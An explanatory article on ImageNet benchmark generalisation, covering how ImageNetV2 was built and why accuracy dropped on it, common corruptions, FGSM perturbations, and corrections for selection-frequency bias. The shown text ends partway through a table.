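# Testing whether ImageNet classifiers generalise: ImageNetV2, common corruptions and small adversarial perturbations

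## ImageNet, test accuracy and three ways of checking it

Image classification means assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers train and compare programs for this task, called classifiers. A classifier's accuracy on 50,000 of those photographs, the original validation set, is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition, as Volkov, Kisel and colleagues note in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Three widely used tests check whether that accuracy holds on other images. ImageNetV2 is a new set of 10,000 images, collected by imitating the original procedure. ImageNet-C is the original validation set with blur, noise and similar damage added. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a method of changing an image very slightly so that one particular classifier gets it wrong.

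### The task and its scores

ImageNet dates from 2009 and takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges sets of English synonyms in a hierarchy. By August 2014 it contained 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, used a much smaller subset, which is what most people now mean by ImageNet. The subset has 1,000 classes, unchanged since 2012, including 120 breeds of dog. It contains 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret and scored entries on their own server. Researchers who wanted to score models themselves needed public labels, so the validation set became the usual test set (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws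 of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*).

ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr and image search engines. For each class, the makers searched for its synonyms, in English and in translation, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check the results. Each worker saw candidate images beside a definition of the class and marked the ones that contained such an object. Several workers voted on each image, and it stayed only if enough of them agreed. The label came from the search query, and workers confirmed or rejected it rather than choosing among the 1,000 classes.

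A classifier produces a score for every class, and its first choice is the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the first choice matches the recorded label. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient, and counts an image as correct if the recorded label is anywhere among the five highest-scoring classes. Write $C_i$ for the recorded label of image $i$, and $c_{i1}, c_{i2}, \dots$ for the classifier's choices in order. Then for $N$ images

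$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,C_i \in \{c_{i1},\dots,c_{ik}\}\,\right],$$

where the term after the sum is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. On the original validation set a single image is worth 0.002 of a percentage point. Blind guessing would earn about 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5.

The contest used the top-5 measure because each image has one label but may show several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the picture doesn't show which of the two the label names. The winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained human has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. With top-5 error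 that low, the stricter top-1 measure separates models better, and papers now usually report it.

Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong differ widely. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. Volkov and colleagues had trained annotators relabel the whole validation set and estimated that about 12% of the labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet object. They also found that a third of the images merit more than one label. The two estimates probably differ partly because the checkers were asked different questions. It is easier to agree that a named object is present than to decide which of 1,000 classes, some with overlapping or garbled definitions, fit a picture. For example, the "tiger cat" class contains many photographs of tigers, although "tiger" is a class of its own.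 Calling such a photograph a tiger counts as an error in top-1 accuracy but not in multi-label accuracy, which accepts a first choice that matches any label the reviewers judged valid.

### Why a held-out score counts as evidence

Researchers want to know how well a classifier generalises, that is, how accurately it labels images it was not trained on. High accuracy on the training images is little evidence of this, because a program that only stored each training image with its label would score 100% on them but could not label any others. So researchers set some images aside, train the classifier on the rest, and then measure its accuracy on the ones they set aside.

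*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats this procedure as statistical estimation. The target is the expected error, the model's average error over an unlimited supply of images from some source, which nobody can compute. The error on the held-out set is an average over a finite sample from the same source. It is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test images are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, though the estimate is then usually less precise.

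The requirement of independent draws from one distribution is usually abbreviated i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". A distribution here is a source of images with its own mix of subjects, viewpoints, cameras and labelling habits. If the photographs that a classifier will process next year come from the same source as the test set, its score applies to them too. If they come from elsewhere, the score alone guarantees nothing. The textbook chapter *Generalization* states that nothing can be said in that case without some further assumption about how the two sources relate. A systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on is called distribution shift.

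ImageNet's own training and validation sets meet the i.i.d. condition only roughly. The makers collected the validation images up to three years after the training images, and Kisel and colleagues found classes where the two sets differ. The training images for "canoe" are mostly canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, while the validation images show kayaks and no canoes. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires, so a classifier that had learned to recognise that building could score 68% on the class without recognising any other planetarium. The images also date from 2012 or earlier, and some classes, such as mobile phones, look different now.

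The test images' independence from the model is also doubtful. In statistical theory, a test set should be locked away until the final evaluation. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that researchers instead put their test sets on the internet for anyone to use as often as they liked. A team that tries fifty variants of a model and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy has let the validation images influence the model, although the model was never trained on them. Adaptive overfitting means gains on a test set that come from this kind of tuning and would vanish on new images.

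### Sampling error

Suppose all the conditions hold. The score still depends on which images happened to land in the test set, in the way that an opinion poll depends on who picked up the phone. Each image is in effect a yes-or-no trial. If the classifier's true accuracy is $p$, its accuracy on $n$ random images varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

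The bound on the right is reached when $p$ is one half. For 10,000 images it is 0.005, or half a percentage point. About 95% of random samples land within two standard deviations of the true value, so a 95% confidence interval on 10,000 images extends at most about one point either way. For 50,000 images it extends about 0.45 of a point either way, and less for accuracies well above one half. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, give the network ResNet-152 a top-1 accuracy of 78.3% on the original validation set, with an interval from 77.9% to 78.7%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many images, as the textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* points out.

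An interval of this kind accounts for random sampling error in one classifier's measured accuracy. It does not account for a change in the source of the images, however large the sample. A million kayak photographs would give a very precise estimate of accuracy on kayaks, but not on canoes. The interval also does not account for selection among many models. If twenty classifiers each have a 95% interval, on average one interval will miss the true accuracy, and luck is more likely to have raised the top model's score than the others'.

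### From pixels to class scores

Each pixel in a digital colour photograph consists of three numbers, for the intensity of red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format these are whole numbers from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Software commonly divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A change of one step, say from 130 to 131, is then 1/255, or about 0.004, and is the smallest change the format can store. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should not treat two images differently when every pixel value differs by less than this step, because the file discards anything finer. Small changes to an image are therefore often measured in multiples of the step, so a limit of 4/255 means that no value may move by more than four steps. The decimal figure depends on the scale a network uses for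 its inputs. On the scale of GoogLeNet, which the paper uses in one demonstration, the smallest step is about 0.007.

A classifier is a long chain of arithmetic applied to an image's pixel values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. The first layer of a neural network computes many weighted sums of these values and passes each through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one score per class, and a final step, the softmax, turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. The weights in these sums determine what the network does, and AlexNet had 60 million of them.

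Training sets the network's weights using a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a given image. The standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

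The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable quantity, that describes how the loss would respond to small changes in those quantities. An entry is positive if raising its quantity slightly raises the loss and negative if doing so lowers the loss, and its size gives the strength of the effect. During training, the quantities are the network's weights. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network, and the training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This happens many thousands of times over the training images.

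One can also do the same calculation with respect to the pixels, holding the weights of a trained network fixed. The resulting gradient has one entry for every pixel value in the image, and the sign of each entry indicates whether brightening or darkening that value would push the network away from the correct answer.

### Three questions about one classifier

All three tests take a finished classifier and leave its weights alone. They differ in the images.

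ImageNetV2 tests the most basic concern, whether accuracy holds up on new images of the same kind. Recht and colleagues collected Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and put them through a similar crowd labelling process. They chose among the images that passed partly by selection frequency, the share of workers who said that a picture belonged to its class. Sampling error on 10,000 images is at most one percentage point either way, so a larger difference between old and new accuracy would need another explanation.

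ImageNet-C tests whether a classifier still recognises the same pictures after ordinary damage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 corruptions by computer to the original validation images, and these are the same for every classifier tested. Some imitate the effects of cameras and weather, such as motion blur, fog or low-light grain, and others imitate digital processing, such as pixelation or heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of every image. The labels stay the same, and the summary score, mean corruption error, measures a model's errors relative to AlexNet's.

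FGSM tests whether small changes to an image can make a particular classifier fail. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values and moves each value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The changes therefore depend on the network as well as the photograph.

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C both measure average performance. A classifier can have a good average and still fail badly on a few images. The average also depends on what goes into it. ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruptions equal weight, though fog and pixelation are hardly equally common in practice. FGSM is an attempt to measure worst-case performance, which Hendrycks and Dietterich write as a minimum, the accuracy that remains under the most damaging change within a fixed limit. This minimum doesn't measure how often such a change would arise by accident, and a single attack gives only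 an upper bound on it. FGSM was designed for speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that it does not find the smallest change that would fool a network. If a classifier fails under FGSM, its worst case is at least that bad, but if it holds up, a stronger attack within the same limit may still succeed.

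## How ImageNetV2 was built and what it showed

Recht and colleagues wanted to know how much of their accuracy on the original validation set classifiers would keep on new images of the same kind. Ideally, they would have used photographs that ImageNet's makers had split off at random and kept hidden for several years, but they knew of no such set. They therefore repeated the collection process as closely as the published record allowed and scored 67 existing models on the new images.

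The ImageNetV2 team imitated ImageNet's validation set rather than its training set. Nearly all the validation images came from Flickr, and a single source is easier to copy than the several search engines used for the training set. Researchers also tune their models on the validation set, so adaptive overfitting should be easiest to see there. The team chose 10,000 images, ten per class, as a compromise. A larger set would have narrowed the confidence intervals but required photographs from a longer span of years, and later ones might differ more from the originals.

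### Finding candidates on Flickr

For each class, the team searched Flickr separately for every WordNet synonym, limiting results to photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013. This period began the day after the final public release of the 2012 contest data. Using the same years as ImageNet would have avoided any change over time, but ImageNet's makers might already have taken most of the good photographs, and the new ones might have been near copies of old images.

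The team sorted the Flickr results by upload date. Sorting by "relevance" or "interestingness" may rely on models trained on ImageNet, and could favour pictures that existing classifiers already recognise.

The ImageNetV2 team began by collecting up to 100 images per class, expecting about one in ten to be good enough. When a class had too few suitable images, they widened the search in a fixed order: adding a word from the parent class, raising the limit to 200 images, extending the period by a year, joining compound words ("dialphone" for "dial phone"), and finally choosing other search terms by hand, including translations. This produced 208,145 candidate images.

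Some of the candidate images were nearly identical. For example, the "horizontal bar" class was full of pictures of the same scene from the 2012 Olympics. The new test set also had to exclude near copies of the original training images, which would test whether a classifier had memorised them, and of the validation images, which would not be new. The team computed each candidate's 30 nearest neighbours under three measures of similarity, inspected the closest pairs and deleted the duplicates.

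### Crowd workers and selection frequency

Most search results were still unsuitable, so the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort them, as ImageNet's makers had done. Each task showed a grid of 48 images for one class, with the class's definition and a link to a Wikipedia page. Workers ticked every image that contained at least one object of that class, regardless of clutter, text or other objects, and left out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers saw each image.

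These ticks give each image its selection frequency. If seven of ten workers tick a photograph for "English foxhound", the figure is 0.7.

Each grid also contained at least six images from the original validation set, three from the same class and three from a related one. To keep workers from easily spotting them, the team resized the new images to the most common size of the old ones and disguised the web addresses of all the images. The team used the old images to check that workers were careful and to measure selection frequencies for old and new images with the same workers. They needed these frequencies because ImageNet's makers had not published the level of agreement they required for each class. Even if they had, workers hired in 2018 might have judged images differently from those hired between 2010 and 2012.

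### Three sampling rules

The team could now choose ten images per class from the pool, and they did so in three ways.

MatchedFrequency, the version that people usually mean by ImageNetV2, matches the distribution of selection frequencies in the original validation set, class by class. This distribution varies a good deal between classes. Images of "African elephant" mostly score between 0.8 and 1.0, while those of "nail" (the fastener) score much lower, because many workers took the word to mean fingernails. For each class, the team sorted the annotated validation images, at least 20 of them, into five equal-width bins from 0 to 1. If half of a class's validation images fell in the top bin, five of its ten new images came from candidates in that bin. When a bin ran out of candidates, the team drew from the next higher one, which affected 0.8% of the images and made the test slightly easier.

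Threshold0.7 takes ten images per class with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. TopImages takes the ten with the highest selection frequency.

After sampling, the team reviewed every image themselves. They compared the ten images chosen for each class with a random sample of its validation images, and removed mislabelled images, near-duplicates, cartoons, blurred or heavily edited pictures, and pictures in which the object was very small. They also corrected visible differences between the two sets. In one revision, about half the "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, which were rarer in the original set, so they replaced some with pictures of live sharks. They repeated the removal and resampling until MatchedFrequency settled, after 33 rounds.

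Such choices are subjective, but they reduced the drop in accuracy rather than causing it. The team saved each revision and, to keep the images independent of the models, ran no classifier on any of them until the set was complete. They then scored a ResNet on every revision and found that reviewing had raised its accuracy by about four points.

### Three possible sources of a drop

Let $S$ be the original test set and $D$ the distribution it came from, and let $S'$ and $D'$ be the new ones. Write $L$ for a model's error rate: $L_S$ is its error on the images in $S$, and $L_D$ its expected error on the whole distribution. Recht and colleagues split the difference between old and new error into three parts:

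$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_D - L_S) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_{S'} - L_{D'}).$$

The identity holds for any model because the middle terms cancel. The left side is positive if a model does worse on the new images. For ResNet-152, the left side is 33.0% minus 21.7%, or 11.3 percentage points.

The adaptivity gap, $L_D - L_S$, is how far tuning on $S$ has lowered a model's measured error there below its true error. The distribution gap, $L_{D'} - L_D$, is the change in error caused by a systematic difference between the old and new sources. The generalisation gap, $L_{S'} - L_{D'}$, is ordinary sampling error, since the new images weren't used to build any of the models.

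Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop. With 10,000 images, a 99.99% confidence interval extends only about two points either way. ResNet-152's drop of 11.3 points is more than twenty times the standard deviation of the difference between two such scores. Sampling could still have systematically favoured harder pictures, but that would be part of the distribution gap, not sampling error.

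One model's pair of scores cannot separate the other two gaps, the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap, because neither $L_D$ nor $L_{D'}$ is observable. The team therefore compared many models from different years.

### The drop and the straight line

The 67 models ranged from Fisher vectors, a method that predates neural networks in this field, through AlexNet to the best networks of 2018. All of them did worse on MatchedFrequency than on the original set. Recht and colleagues summarise the drop as 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy, and in their full results the 64 neural networks lost between 10.3 and 13.6. The best model on the original set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.1%, roughly the level of the yearly contest's winners in 2013 and 2014, so the drop is equivalent to about five years of progress.

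The ranking hardly changed. No model moved more than five places out of 67 in top-1 accuracy, and most moved by two or fewer. Old accuracy also predicts new accuracy closely, through a straight line fitted to the neural networks:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2,$$

with both accuracies in percent. The 95% interval is 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope and −26.0 to −17.8 for the offset. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original set, so the line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. It actually scored 67.0%, with an interval from 66.1% to 67.9%.

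The sampling rule changed these numbers a great deal, even though all three sets used the same image pool and the same workers, and the team had checked the labels in each.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 (points) | Average change in top-5 (points) | ResNet-152 top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – | – | 78.3% |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 | 67.0% |
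| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 75.3% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 | 80.3% |

Average top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between MatchedFrequency and TopImages. That is as large as the full range of accuracies among the networks developed after AlexNet, excluding SqueezeNet, a small network designed to match AlexNet's accuracy. A reader would conclude that classifiers generalise perfectly well from TopImages alone, but the opposite from MatchedFrequency alone. Recht and colleagues take this as evidence for the distribution gap, since the way people filter photographs can change accuracy by more than ten points even when the photographs come from the same source.

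Selection frequency does not capture everything that makes an image hard, however. Threshold0.7 images have a much higher average selection frequency than the original images (0.85 against 0.71), yet models classify them less accurately. Among images that 40% to 60% of workers selected, models did about 20 points worse on the new images than on the old ones, and in the lowest and highest selection-frequency bins they did 5 to 10 points worse. Later researchers have attributed the remaining difference to statistical bias in the estimated frequencies or, as in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), to the new images more often deserving several labels.

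### What the slope says about overfitting

Many people expected a different culprit, adaptive overfitting, after years of tuning on the same validation images.

Recht and colleagues reason that later models should overfit the validation set most, because each generation builds on choices that earlier teams made by looking at the validation score. Part of the later models' lead would then disappear on new images. For example, if one model scores 70% on the original set and another scores 80%, and half of the second model's lead came from overfitting, it should lead by only about five points on the new images. The fitted line instead gives 57.5% and 68.6%, a lead of 11.1 points. Overfitting that grows from one generation to the next would push the slope of the line below 1, but the measured slope is above 1.

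A slope above 1 does not exclude a penalty of the same size for every model. If tuning had added five points to each model's score on the original set, losing that bonus would lower every new score equally, shifting the line down without changing its slope. The offset of −20.2 could include such a penalty. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" acknowledges this and says that a test for it would probably need new images drawn from exactly the original distribution. For future datasets, the paper recommends a "super hold-out", an extra test set that the makers lock away for several years.

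A second experiment makes a large constant penalty from tuning less likely. The team set aside five groups of 50,000 ImageNet training images each. For each group, they trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining training images plus the original validation set, then tested it on that group. Top-5 accuracy on the five groups ranged from 92.55% to 92.62%, against 92.5% on the original validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If tuning had inflated scores on the original validation images in particular, the five groups should have scored lower. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers also choose training settings that work well on the training images, so those images may not be entirely neutral either.

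The one exception to the pattern is top-5 accuracy on TopImages, where the slope is 0.88, clearly below 1. This may be a sign of overfitting, but the best models there score about 97%, so their gains would shrink anyway with so little room left to improve. The paper leaves the question open.

The ImageNetV2 paper gives two possible reasons why years of reusing a test set might do so little harm. First, Blum and Hardt's work on machine learning competitions showed that a test set can survive a very large number of evaluations if entrants interact with it only in a restricted way, and the research community may unintentionally follow a similar discipline. Second, the models people build may be too alike for choosing among them to exploit a test set's quirks. They share a training set and a training method, and all reach high training accuracy. On a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, the networks made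 many of the same mistakes, which fits the second explanation, but the paper says its experiments give little basis for choosing between the two.

### A model of difficulty and skill

Recht and colleagues show how 64 different networks could fall on one line, using a simple model in which images differ only in difficulty and classifiers differ only in skill.

The model uses the probit scale for accuracy. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below $x$. The probit scale applies the inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, about 84% to 1, and about 98% to 2. Going from 50% to 60% is a much smaller step on this scale than going from 89% to 99%.

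Give each image a difficulty $\tau$, and suppose that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Give classifier $j$ a skill $s_j$, and let its chance of getting an image right be

$$\Phi(s_j - \tau).$$

A classifier has a one-half chance of labelling an image correctly when its skill equals the image's difficulty, and this chance rises towards 1 as skill exceeds difficulty. The classifier's accuracy on the test set is the average of this chance over all the images.

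The average has a simple form. $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$, independent of $\tau$, is at most $s_j - \tau$. That is the same as the probability that $Z + \tau$ is at most $s_j$. The sum of two independent normal variables is itself normal, and here it has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$. The accuracy $\alpha_j$ is therefore

$$\alpha_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\alpha_j) = \frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}.$$

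Now take two test sets, with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2$. Solving the equation for the first set gives the skill, $s_j = \mu_1 + \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}\;\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,1})$. Putting this into the equation for the second set gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,2}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,1}) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

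The skill $s_j$ no longer appears, and $u$ and $v$ depend only on the two test sets, so every classifier lies on the same line. If the second set is harder on average, $v$ is negative. If the second set's difficulties vary more, $u$ is less than 1.

The probit line also fits the data better over a wide range of accuracies. The weakest Fisher vector model scored 21.2% on the old images and 15.0% on the new ones, where the ordinary line predicts 3.3%. On the probit scale, a single line fits all 67 models, from 21% to 83%. Recht and colleagues warn that the probit model isn't meant as the true explanation. They use the normal distribution for convenience, and other smooth S-shaped curves would give similar results.

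Switching from percentage points to the probit scale affects the argument about overfitting. When images become uniformly harder, a model near 60% accuracy loses more percentage points than a model near 80%, so the slope in percentage points would be above 1 even without overfitting. On the probit scale, the line from the weakest of the 67 models to the strongest has a slope of about 0.93. Within the difficulty model, this could mean that the new images vary more in difficulty, or that better models gained slightly more from tuning on the old set. The results still rule out the possibility that progress on ImageNet was mostly an illusion, but a small adaptivity gap that grows with accuracy could go unnoticed.

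### The same experiment on CIFAR-10

The team had first tried the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected about 2,000 new images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, matched them to the original mix of search keywords, and tested 30 models. The 2019 paper extended this to 34 models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, the order of the models barely changed, and the fitted line was steeper than on ImageNet:

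$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7.$$

On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell only from 98.4% on the original test set to 95.5% on the new one, while standard ResNets lost about eight points. The slope of new accuracy against original accuracy stays above 1 on the probit scale too, at about 1.04 between the weakest and strongest models. The case against growing overfitting is therefore stronger for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, even though researchers have probably tuned on CIFAR-10 more heavily, since it is small and experiments on it take little compute.

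CIFAR-10's small size also let the team test other explanations. Retuning one network's training settings raised its accuracy on the new images only from 85.3% to 85.8%, and adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training set helped just as little. About 8% of the original test images were near copies of training images, but this inflated the original scores by less than one point. A network trained to tell old images from new ones was right at best 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

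They also asked nine graduate students to label the images that models found hardest, about 5% of each set, without telling them which set an image came from. Four students did better on the old images and five on the new, with an average score 0.8 points higher on the new ones. The new images seem to be harder for the networks but not for people. This result is only preliminary, as the paper notes, with nine people and 115 new images.

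### Newer models

Freiesleben and Zezulka report the same pattern of large drops and stable rankings on newer replacements for ImageNet, such as LAIONet and ImageNot. ImageNetV2 is still in use. For example, *U-JEPA* (2026) includes all 10,000 matched-frequency images in its tests.

Newer models lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a family of models that learn from images paired with text. They classify "zero-shot", comparing a photograph with a written description of each class instead of learning the classes from ImageNet's labelled training images. The table compares their scores with the accuracy the 2019 line would predict for them.

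| SigLIP 2 model (image width in pixels) | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) | 2019 line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 (256) | 74.0% | 66.9% | 7.1 | 61.9% |
| B/16 (224) | 78.2% | 71.4% | 6.8 | 66.6% |
| L/16 (512) | 83.5% | 77.8% | 5.7 | 72.5% |
| g/16 (384) | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 | 74.2% |

The B/16 model scores almost the same as ResNet-152 on the original images and 4.4 points higher on the new ones. All four models lie about five points above the line, a margin that later researchers call effective robustness. They still lose five to seven points on the new images, even though they did not learn the classes from ImageNet's labelled photographs. This suggests that at least part of the drop comes from the new test images or their labels.

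## Why accuracy fell on ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the ImageNetV2 images were slightly harder than the original ones, but they could not say why. Later researchers investigated four possible causes, which were noise in the crowd workers' votes, photographs that show several objects, the style of the photographs and wrong labels. Noise in the votes has the best evidence and may account for about two thirds of the drop in accuracy.

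### Lucky photographs

The ImageNetV2 team matched old and new images on selection frequency so that the two sets would be equally hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching made the new set harder. A selection frequency based on ten workers is an estimate, and by chance some images get an estimate above their true frequency.

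Their analogy uses two piles of coins. Pile A holds rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B holds fair coins. Someone who wants coins from B that match those in A flips every coin ten times and keeps the B coins that came up heads each time, which about one fair coin in 1,024 will do. The chosen coins then have the same record as those in pile A, so no further study of those ten flips could tell them apart. Ten new flips would show the difference, because the fair coins would land heads only about half the time.

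Most of the original validation images were good examples of their class, because ImageNet's makers had already thrown out the images that few workers recognised. Most of the Flickr candidates were poor search results. Suppose seven of ten workers tick an original image and seven of ten tick a Flickr candidate. The Flickr image is more likely to have got its seven ticks by luck, because its pool contains many more mediocre images. Matching images by their number of ticks therefore tends to pair an original image with a slightly worse new one, even though the votes on any single image are unbiased.

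A toy model gives a rough size for the effect. Let $s$ be an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. Suppose $s$ follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ in the Flickr pool and $\text{Beta}(a+1,b)$ in the original set. The average of $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ is $a/(a+b)$, so with $a=b=2$ the average is 0.5 in the pool and 0.6 in the original set.

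To copy the original distribution exactly, the team would have to accept each Flickr image with a probability proportional to $s$. They cannot see $s$, only the number of ticks $k$ from $n$ workers. Matching on $k$ amounts to accepting an image with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{k+a}{n+a+b}.$$

An image with true frequency $s$ gets $ns$ ticks on average, so its average chance of acceptance is proportional to $(ns+a)/(n+a+b)$. With ten workers and $a=b=2$, that is $(10s+2)/14$. An image that no worker would ever tick should have a weight of 0 but gets 2/14, and an image that every worker would tick should have a weight of 1 but gets only 12/14. Over the whole pool, the distribution of true frequencies in the new set comes out as

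$$\frac{n}{n+a+b}\,\text{Beta}(a+1,b) \;+\; \frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\,\text{Beta}(a,b).$$

The new set is thus a mixture in which a share $(a+b)/(n+a+b)$ looks like the unfiltered pool and the rest has the distribution that the team wanted. With $a=b=2$ this share is 4/14, or 29%, for ten workers, and 4/44, or 9%, for forty. Adding workers shrinks the share but never brings it to zero. In the ten-worker case the new images would have an average true frequency of 0.57, while the ten votes used for the matching would still average 0.60. As with the coins, the team cannot detect the problem from the data it used to choose the images.

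### Forty new votes per image

The values $a=b=2$ are only for illustration. To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image, for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set. Each grid of 48 images contained ten from each set, 22 other Flickr images and six controls from other classes. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the ImageNetV2 images, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points. In the 2018 votes, the averages were 71% and 73%, so the ImageNetV2 images went from two points higher than the originals to 4.5 points lower.

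Both averages rose substantially. Engstrom's team thinks this is because they paid workers more, admitted only those with an approval rate above 95%, shuffled the order of the pictures and put more good images in each grid. Workers could not tell which set a picture came from, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

The team also looked for the bias in the 2018 votes, where no change of setup can interfere.

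- They repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as it should if noise is the cause.
- They matched images using five votes and kept the other votes aside. The chosen images averaged 0.71 on the votes used for matching, the same as the original set, but only 0.69 on the votes kept aside.
- They removed candidates that fewer than two of four held-out workers had ticked, and then matched again using other votes. The resulting set had almost the same average selection frequency as before, but models scored about three points higher on it. If the matching worked, the quality of the starting pool would make no difference.

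The second check shows a shortfall of two points in selection frequency, less than half the 4.5-point shortfall in the new votes. Engstrom and colleagues reply that average selection frequency is a poor guide to the effect on accuracy. For example, if half the workers ticked nothing, the difference between the averages would halve, but the images would be just as hard to classify.

### From 11.7 points to 3.6

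Suppose we could reweight the ImageNetV2 images so that their true selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the original set. Call a model's accuracy on the reweighted images $A_{\text{rew}}$. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{rew}}) + (A_{\text{rew}} - A_{\text{new}}).$$

The second part is the drop caused by the mismatch in selection frequency. The first part needs some other explanation. The total drop averaged 11.7 ± 1.0 points across the models that Engstrom's team tested. They estimated $A_{\text{rew}}$ in three ways.

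The simplest correction is to treat the 40-vote frequencies as the true ones. The team grouped the new images by number of ticks, computed accuracy in each group, and averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of the original set. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points and left a gap of 5.7 points. Forty votes are still noisy, so this estimate has a milder form of the same bias.

The jackknife, a standard statistical method, estimates the bias that remains by leaving out one worker at a time. If the bias is $c/n$ for $n$ workers, then estimates from $n-1$ and $n$ workers differ by

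$$\frac{c}{n-1} - \frac{c}{n} = \frac{c}{n(n-1)},$$

and multiplying this difference by $n-1$ gives back $c/n$, the whole bias. Subtracting it left a gap of 4.6 points. The team found that the reweighted accuracy rises slightly faster than this rule predicts as workers are added, so the jackknife probably corrects too little.

The last method models the noise directly. It describes the true selection frequencies in each set as a mixture of three beta distributions, and treats each vote as a coin flip that selects the image with probability equal to its true frequency. It fits a smooth curve relating a model's accuracy to that frequency. This left a gap of 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5, so selection frequency accounted for the other 8.1 points.

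| Correction | Gap left (points) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | Matching on ten votes made the sets equally hard |
| Reweighting by observed frequencies | 5.7 | Forty votes show an image's true selection frequency |
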